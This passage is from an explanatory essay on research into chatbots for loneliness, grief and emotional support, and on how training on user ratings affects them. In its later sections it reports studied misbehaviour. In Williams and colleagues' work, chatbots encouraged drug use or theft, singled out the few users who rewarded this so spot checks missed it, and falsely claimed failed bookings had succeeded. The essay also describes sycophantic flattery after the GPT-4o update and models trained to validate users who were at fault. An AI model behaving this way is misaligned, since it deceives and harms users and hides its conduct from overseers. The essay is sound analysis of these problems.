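The chatbot and the person each reduced loneliness by about 7 points, and people felt less lonely after the chatbot than they had expected. Loneliness fell further among people who mistook the chatbot for a person, which may be relief that depends on that belief. But only 37% of those the researchers tried to deceive believed they were talking to a person, and the researchers left out the rest. People who are easily convinced may differ from the others in other ways.

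Each group had only 32 to 58 people, and the "person" was a stranger doing the same paid online task. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3, so it was far less capable than today's chatbots. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot also reduced loneliness over a week of use.

A longer trial comparing a chatbot with a person had a different result. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another new student they didn't know, some texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

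404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot named Sam or journaled. Sam improved students' moods more than journaling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show care in return when texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel they matter when they can support someone else, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do.

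Li's explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that another new student at the same university might become a friend, suggest a party or wave across a lecture hall, and Sam could do none of this. A stranger in another country might have helped less than a fellow student.

The two experiments also measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt at that moment, while the Canadian researchers used a longer questionnaire about things like feeling left out or lacking companionship. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for an evening even if they still have no one to eat lunch with.

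*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no overall effect on loneliness when it compared 21 days with a companion chatbot to 21 days of word games. People who most wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends.

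### People who already use companions

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who already used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters such as a mentor, a boyfriend or someone from a film. Unlike people in trials, these adults were talking to chatbots without researchers asking them to. Of those surveyed, 237 also donated their conversations.

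While 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the service, 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. People sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated conversations. Some of this was role-play, and people chose which conversations to donate, so the figure may not be typical. Still, it suggests that asking people for their main motive misses much of the companionship they get. Comfort similarly often comes up in the middle of a practical task.

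People who used the chatbots for companionship had lower well-being than other users. This was true whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated motive, their description of the chatbot or their conversations. When the researchers used stated motive, the gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves.

These results can't show that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy, because the survey measured everything only once. Unhappy people may seek a companion, or a divorce may cause both the unhappiness and the search. As an invented example, suppose lonely people start with a well-being score of 40 out of 100, everyone else starts with 70, and only the lonely people use a companion. If the companion raises their score by 5 points, a survey will still find that companion users score 25 points lower than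 everyone else.

The gap was less than half as large when the researchers adjusted for how many friends and relatives people could confide in as when they adjusted for how intensively people used the chatbots.

People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* also claims that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots," but the survey didn't measure anyone's loneliness before and after. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree regardless of how many confidants people had. The survey therefore gives no evidence that companions make up for a lack of friends, or that they are worst for people who have few.

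Following people over time gives better evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more for social purposes later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months afterward. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and advised against calling the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could explain it.

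That survey measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence is therefore stronger that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier.

### What people choose next time

A chatbot could gradually displace the people in someone's life by changing whom they prefer to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports two experiments on this. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, told them which it was, and gave them five minutes to talk by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

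About two-thirds of people wanted AI. They expected a person to be slightly more supportive than AI but much more judgmental. Those who wanted a person expected one to be far more supportive and no more judgmental.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that people who had wanted AI and got it were the most positive. On a 7-point scale, they were 1.2 points more satisfied than people who had wanted AI but got a person. People who had wanted a person but got AI were about half a point more satisfied than those who got a human partner, but they did not find their partner more empathic or enjoyable. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether people had wanted AI or a person.

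The title suggests that choosing AI makes its support better, but the researchers could assign only people's partners and not their preferences. People who ask for AI may just like it more. Either way, an experiment that doesn't separate people by preference will overstate how much AI would help someone who wants support from a person.

After the conversation, the researchers asked people whether they would choose AI or a person next time. Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it in future, whatever they wanted at first. But comparing these figures with people's original choices gives a different impression.

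| Assigned partner | Wanted AI before | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| A person | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to AI barely changed how many people wanted to talk to AI. Most of the difference came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do so again. The before and after questions were worded slightly differently, so the changes are approximate. People also found their human partners less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.2 points out of 7. For people who turn to a chatbot because they fear judgment, one conversation with a kind stranger might correct an exaggerated fear that talking to a chatbot would not change.

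A month of conversations with AI shifted whom people said they would want to talk to about personal issues. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a 28-day trial for OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* uses the same trial to report these preferences, and participants could pick both AI and a person.

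| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Personal conversations made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in a person. Interest in AI rose almost as much among people who could talk about anything, though only about a tenth of their conversations were for emotional support. At the end, more than 70% of people in every group still said they would choose a person. These are answers to a survey question, and nobody checked whom people actually confided in.

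The assigned topics and voices made no significant difference to the trial's main outcomes, such as loneliness and time spent with other people. People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialized less, but that may be because lonely people have more reason to use it. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. A change in preferences may also take longer than a month to affect a friendship.

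### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can also test displacement by taking chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt they had more support. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood did not improve significantly, and they worked about as much as before.

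Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. But a chatbot used for practical tasks can still displace company without providing any. Some people said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked AI, such as a recipe. The man with the visa application might likewise have asked a coworker who had been through the process, and stayed for coffee.

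The effect is small and the evidence has gaps. Of the people who gave up AI for two weeks, 42% described little or no change in their social lives. People knew what they had given up and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate than the two-week group (26% compared with 14%), though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this.

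Giving up AI might matter more to people who use it for companionship, because they would lose a source of comfort. It might also matter less, because they would lose a reason not to call someone.

### After a death

A widow can't bring her husband back, so comfort is more plausibly the whole benefit in grief than anywhere else. But mourners also have to rebuild their lives. Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed in 1999 that people cope with bereavement by moving back and forth between the loss itself and the practical changes it brings, such as learning to do the taxes or going to a party alone. A chatbot that only talked with a widow about her husband would help her cope with the loss but not with those changes.

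Many psychologists once thought that mourners had to detach from the dead to recover. In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that healthy mourners often keep a relationship with the person who died. A widow might wear her husband's watch, talk to him while she cooks, or ask herself what he would have said about the car. *Remember You* (2026) describes such bonds as a natural part of mourning that can help people find meaning in a loss and reconnect with others. Research on whether the bonds themselves help has had mixed results, partly because the people who are suffering most may also keep the strongest bonds.

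A chatbot can support this kind of bond by listening while the widow talks about her husband. It can also imitate him, using his messages or a description of how he spoke. People call such simulations griefbots or deadbots. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used the website Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica, about eight years after her death. He knew it was a program but still found the conversations comforting.

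Most of what researchers know about these uses comes from interviews. Xygkou and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed 10 mourners who had used chatbots as listeners, friends or simulations of the dead. The mourners valued being able to talk at any hour without wearing anyone out, and some used a simulation to say things they had never managed to say. For some, chatbots made it easier to be with other people instead of replacing them, because the mourners no longer worried about burdening others with their grief. But people who found a chatbot upsetting may have stopped using it and been less likely to volunteer, and interviews can't show how the mourners would have felt without one.

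Unlike a watch or a photograph, a simulation can confuse a mourner's memories because it produces new sentences. A simulated husband might forgive the widow for not calling the doctor sooner, or fondly recall a holiday they never took. *Remember You* notes that a deadbot's apparent personality can change as people talk to it. After a year, she might have trouble separating what her husband said from what the program made up. She could lose some of her memory of him by using it for comfort, even if she knows throughout that it is a program.

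Ending an AI simulation of a dead person, or deadbot, can also be hard. In a 2024 article, the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagined a deadbot of a parent that keeps messaging adult children who never asked for it and can't cancel it. They want companies to offer a dignified way to retire deadbots. A widow who deleted one without some kind of farewell might feel she was losing her husband again.

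### Mourning with others, and treatment

Other people who loved the husband can give the widow something that neither a chatbot nor a simulation can. His sister may know what he was like at nine. She is grieving too, so the widow can comfort her in return, and Li's explanation suggests that this would make the widow less lonely. If the widow talks to a chatbot every night and stops answering his sister's calls, both women lose company.

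Friends often go back to their own lives within weeks of a funeral, and some avoid the subject. A widow who has told the story of the hospital five times may prefer to tell it to a chatbot the sixth time and talk to her friends about something else.

Comfort could also delay treatment. Most people's grief eases without treatment, but for some it stays intense and disabling. American psychiatrists can diagnose prolonged grief disorder in an adult when, at least a year after a death, the person still longs for the dead person or is preoccupied with them nearly every day, has several other symptoms, and can't live normally. Estimates of how common the disorder is vary widely, but some researchers say it affects about 1 in 10 bereaved adults.

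The disorder is treatable. In a 2014 trial by Katherine Shear and colleagues, 151 older people with severe, lasting grief received either a therapy designed for it or a standard therapy for depression. About 71% of those given the grief therapy improved substantially, compared with 32% of those given the depression therapy. In the grief therapy, people repeatedly tell the story of the death, return to places they have avoided, and plan for a future without the person who died.

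Although a death cannot be undone, people can recover from prolonged grief, and comfort could delay that recovery. The earlier calculation left out this possible harm. A simulated husband who chats about dinner every evening could make it easier for the widow to avoid the fact that he has died, which is nearly the opposite of what she is asked to do in the therapy. The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann has argued for regulating such simulations as medical devices, partly because mourners may come to depend on them. A therapist could perhaps use one for a limited purpose, such as saying goodbye, and *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) considers the prospects and ethics of doing so.

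In the first weeks after a death, a chatbot has little reason to treat a widow's nightly messages as a problem. If she is still writing every night eighteen months later and has stopped leaving the house, it should tell her that she may have prolonged grief disorder and that treatment often works.

### People who have no one else

For people who have no friend to call, like many of those Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, it is fairer to compare talking to a chatbot with doing nothing than with talking to a friend. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who did nothing became about 5 points lonelier in 15 minutes, while people who talked to a chatbot became about 7 points less lonely.

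Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian trial, similarly told UBC that university students have many chances to meet people, so AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly. An 85-year-old who can't leave home and has outlived his friends can't text a classmate, and he has less human company that a chatbot could displace.

AI companions may help prevent some suicides. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped keep them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what they would have done without it. But anyone making a rule to keep lonely people away from AI companions to protect their friendships would have to consider these users.

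The widow has no one to talk to at three in the morning, but she can call her husband's sister at noon. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* proposes that chatbots encourage people in emotional conversations to reach out to others as well. A chatbot might ask the widow whether there is anyone she would like to see this week and offer to help her write the message. If she says there is nobody, repeating the suggestion would only remind her of that. The chatbot could mention a bereavement group or a telephone befriending service once, then go back to keeping her company.

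## What user ratings measure, and what training on them does

A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings treats the widow's rating and the rating from the man with the wrong visa date as the same kind of evidence. Some simple arithmetic shows why this is a mistake.

### A model with two kinds of benefit

Suppose each reply gets two scores out of 10, one for how it makes the person feel and one for the result it leads to outside their feelings. If *w* is the share of the benefit that comes from feeling, then

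benefit = *w* × feeling + (1 − *w*) × outside result

The value of *w* is 1 for a purely comfort-seeking request, 0 for a purely instrumental one, and in between for a mixed one. Assume for now that a rating tracks only the feeling.

A soothing reply might score 8 for feeling and 2 for the result, while a candid one might score 5 and 7. Raters prefer the soothing reply by 8 to 5, whatever weight *w* feeling has in the benefit. The soothing reply's benefit is 2 + 6*w* and the candid reply's is 7 − 2*w*, so the soothing reply is better only when *w* is above 0.625.

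| Person | *w* | Benefit of soothing reply | Benefit of candid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Woman with the lump | 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Man with the visa application | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Ratings favor the better reply for the widow and the worse one for the other two. A different fixed weight wouldn't solve this. If the reward counted feelings and results equally, the candid reply would score higher for all three, 6 to 5, even though the widow is better served by comfort. A chatbot can learn to answer different messages differently, but it will learn to comfort the widow and be frank with the other two only if the reward depends on the kind of request.

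The assumption about ratings is a little unfair, because people do notice some bad results. The man would have given a thumbs down if he had known the deadline. But he asked because he didn't know it, and ratings are least informative about results in cases like his.

Even when *w* is 1, a rating at the end of a chat doesn't measure what happens later. Suppose the widow lies awake with guilt. Pure sympathy might bring her to 8 tonight and 4 tomorrow, while a reply that also helps her examine the guilt might bring her to 7 tonight and 6 tomorrow. The second reply does more for her over the two days, but tonight's rating would be higher for the first. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, early reactions also overstated later approval. Similarly, the woman who kept asking about her scan could truthfully rate every answer as helpful while her anxiety grew.

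### Replika's question

Some developers ask users directly about their feelings. Replika occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask "How does this conversation make you feel?" Users can choose "Better", "The same" or "Worse", or close the question without answering. The company tells users that their answers help train its AI, both for them and for other users.

This is close to the right question for the widow, but her answer can't show how much of her recovery came from the reply and how much would have happened anyway. Someone who felt much worse may also have closed the app before the question appeared. If the woman with the lump used Replika, she would honestly answer "Better," even though the reply kept her at home.

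### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for making users feel better. In this method, the model tries out replies, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Another language model played the users, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

Each simulated user has a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator works out how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation ends early if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

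The hidden intentions cover much of the range from comfort to practical help:

| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| To hear that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Help reflecting on what happened and growing from it | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problem | 66 |
| Deep empathy, beyond simple comfort | 64 |
| Someone to listen while they vent | 63 |
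| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that gets them out of a difficulty | 58 |
| Sincere praise for something they did | 57 |

The reward is the same for all eight. A simulated user who wants advice is satisfied if the advice feels helpful, because nobody tries it out.

The method served its own goal very well. Wang and colleagues' training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a 100-point test of emotional support, about level with GPT-4o at the time. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%, and the model lost little of its mathematical ability.

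Its style changed too. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), every version started on the solution side, and the two that reasoned before replying finished near +4. Praise and deep empathy became more common, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward kept the model from exploiting. That description fits when someone wants to vent, but for the woman with the lump, advice is the most important part of the reply. But the best version learned to give its occasional advice when it helped the simulated user's mood, and a version that replied without reasoning first became better at proposing practical steps.

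The researchers call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator derives it through set steps of reasoning. But a developer can't check the score as they could check a sum, because there is no real person whose feelings could confirm it. Wang and colleagues do report that the scores correlate with an established questionnaire about relationships. The outcome also depends on the simulated users' temperament. When the researchers made them more reserved and harder to please, the best version reached only 66.4, and the version without reasoning fell from 61.7 to 19.8.

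The same model, DeepSeek-V3, normally played the users in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to please DeepSeek-V3. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with three newer models as judges. The trained model still scored far higher, between 47 and 65, compared with 8 to 32 for the untrained model. But on a different test of emotional intelligence, training made almost no difference. The score went from 42.5 to 44.2 under one judge and from 32.1 to 32.0 under another.

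### When some users want to be told they were right

RLVER uses the same kind of reward for every simulated user, so users who want different things all shape one model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested how this affects the candor of the model's replies. They count 24.6% of RLVER's users as secretly wanting validation, which matches the combined share of those who want to hear that they were not at fault and those who want praise. They trained the same small model several times, varying the share of validation-seeking users from none to half, and gave each version 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The Reddit community had judged half of the writers to be in the wrong.

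Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault writers that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. The figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. The increase was 11 points when at-fault writers asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, and 13 points when they didn't. The trained model could still distinguish at-fault writers from the others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group.

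Zhang and colleagues also tried stating the user's goal during training. The model then sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of at-fault users with other goals. Without stated goals, training made the model more validating toward everybody. Neither kind of training helps the man who wants to hear that snapping at his partner was understandable, because approval of that kind made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments less willing to make amends.

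Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly missed the change. Zhang and colleagues used a small model and simulated users, but they also examined six models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. According to both AI judges, five of the six sided more often than the original models with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

### Two early failures with simulated users

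Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how much worse a model's behavior can get when users reward harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In the therapy setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated replies highly when they supported this. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users rewarded such replies and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, so a random check of its conversations would almost always have found good behavior.

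In the booking setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, to carry on as though it had not yet tried, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In the model above, *w* is close to 0 here, since the user wants a ticket. The rating was high because the user wrongly believed they had one.

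Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but became better at talking people out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests.

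The researchers designed these users to reward bad behavior, and no real people took part, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice. It does show that a small minority of ratings can be enough to cause it. If 2% of real users sometimes reward harmful replies, there is reason to worry about training on everyone's ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving real user ratings was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

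OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

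A modest change in how much user ratings count toward the reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid reply 7 and a flattering one 5, while users rate them 5 and 8. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the candid reply scores higher, 6.4 to 5.9. At 50%, the flattering reply does, 6.5 to 6.

Ratings failed a second time when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The company tried it on a small number of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. Their ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem, since training on ratings had helped cause it.

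OpenAI only partly blames user ratings, and because several things changed at once, outsiders can't work out how much the ratings contributed. The company still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### What people rate highly in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem, which they call disempowerment, in conversations with Claude. They consider a person disempowered if they end up with false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm that strangers are spying on someone, declare a partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or write every message in a courtship.

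Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. Counting moderate cases too, the share was highest where people bring mixed requests: about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health, compared with less than 1% in software development.

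The ratings evidence comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over the previous year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed signs that people had acted against their own values or judgment, and these people often said they regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then felt that it didn't sound like them. But ratings were still above average when a conversation showed signs that people had adopted a false belief, since someone who now believes that their neighbors are spying on them, for example, has no reason to think the conversation went badly.

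People can therefore give lower ratings once they recognize a harm, which is encouraging for methods that collect ratings later. But Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same people from satisfaction to regret. The ratings also came only from users who chose to leave one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers also tested a grader that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, a kind developers use in preference training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the grader to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall. Such a grader appears safer than raw ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

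### Rating a reply after the consequences

One remedy is to let people see what a reply led to before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why this should help. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making people too optimistic. In the visa case, the man cares only about the result, but he may expect a better result from a confident wrong date than from an honest suggestion to check.

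In hindsight simulation, a chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who decides what to buy. Another model then simulates the result, such as whether a television has the resolution the shopper needed. A simulated judge rates the advice only after the result is known. The chatbot can affect that result only by influencing what the shopper buys.

The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both with 200 people on shopping tasks. Satisfaction runs from 1 to 5. The value of a purchase runs from −1, for an item that lacks what the person needed, to 1, for the cheapest suitable item. Buying nothing counts as 0.

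| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues also found that the chatbot trained on hindsight did better on general tests of truthfulness, though it had been trained only on shopping.

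Shopping suits this method because the result is quick and clear. The visa question would suit it too, if the simulation used the correct rules. It is harder to see how the method would work for the widow, because any simulated account of how she feels a month later would be another model's guess about feelings, with the same weakness as RLVER's emotion scores.

For the woman with the lump, even ratings given in hindsight could favor the wrong reply. Suppose a chatbot tells 50 women "it's nothing", and 49 of them later learn that this was true. Those 49 might rate the reply 5 out of 5, and the one who delayed treatment for cancer would rate it 1, for an average of 4.92. If everybody gave a candid reply a 4, the false reassurance would score higher. A five-point scale can't reflect how much worse a late diagnosis is than an anxious evening. To get this case right, a developer would have to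 weight outcomes by how serious they are, or base the reward on what the chatbot could have known at the time.

### Asking again later

A developer can also wait and ask real users how things turned out. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In August 2025, it added in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots check in with users from time to time.

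So far these are only plans, and their effects will depend largely on what the companies measure. OpenAI says that when people spend less time in ChatGPT, it is often a sign that the product worked, but it also treats people coming back each day, week or month as a sign that the product is useful. The woman who asks every evening whether her scan missed something would count as a success on the second measure.

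Answers to a question asked later are also harder to interpret. If the widow feels better after a month, the improvement may be mostly due to the passage of time. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare how they are doing a month later. This would show which version is better on average, but not which of her 40 conversations helped. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product and never see the question. And as the ratings from people with false beliefs suggest, some users will still be satisfied because they never found out that their beliefs were false.

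### Different rewards for different requests

If the two-part model is right, developers should change the reward to fit the request. Huang and colleagues have built a version of this for emotional support. Before a reply is scored, a separate model uses the conversation so far to set the weights for three qualities: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings, and helping them move forward. The weights add up to 1 and can change with every message. For the man with the apology, acknowledgment might count for 60% when he admits his guilt and only 20% when he asks what to do about it.

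The researchers trained the model that sets the weights partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. AI models judged all three of their tests, and results improved on each when the researchers replaced RLVER's emotion reward with this model's scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score for emotional support rose from 53.1 to 98.9. On the test where RLVER had barely helped, the gain was much smaller, from 44.0 to 59.6 with the same judge.

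This addresses the fixed weights but not the missing outside result. All three qualities concern how well a reply supports the person, and none requires checking whether its advice is correct. A broader system would score answers about visa deadlines against the official rules and replies to the widow by how she feels, but it would have to classify each request correctly. If it mistook the message about the lump for a comfort-seeking request and set *w* at 0.9, the soothing reply would win by 7.4 to 5.2. Relying on what users say they want would not be safe either, because stating the goal led Zhang and colleagues' model to side with nearly every validation-seeker.

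A safer design would require every reply to be accurate, whatever the value of *w*. The system would first reject any reply that claims more than the chatbot can know, then choose among the rest according to the person's needs. "It's nothing" would be rejected, however comforting it was. The widow could still get a kind reply, since it wouldn't need to contain anything false.

### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

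Anthropic relied on written principles instead of users' reactions when it retrained Claude to be less sycophantic. Claude had been sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic started with relationships because they were the more common topic, making up 12% of guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

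People pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Anthropic thinks Claude has more trouble staying neutral when it has only one side of the story and the person keeps pushing back.

The company collected the ways people pushed back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and built them into the invented relationship problems it used to train Claude. To test the result, it had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier models had given in, as though the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026 and since overtaken,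 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations and also improved on other topics.

In one test conversation, a person asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

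Anthropic used feedback to find conversations worth studying. The test conversations came from people who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but the reward in this training did not depend on which button they had pressed, which avoids rewarding the chatbot for pleasing people.

Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training, because many other things changed between the two models. Another Claude model measured the sycophancy, so the models that wrote, graded and tested the replies may share blind spots. The transcripts also don't include what people did next, and a less sycophantic answer about a partner could still be bad advice. A grader that penalizes agreement too readily could also train a chatbot to argue with a widow who rightly says she did everything she could for her husband.
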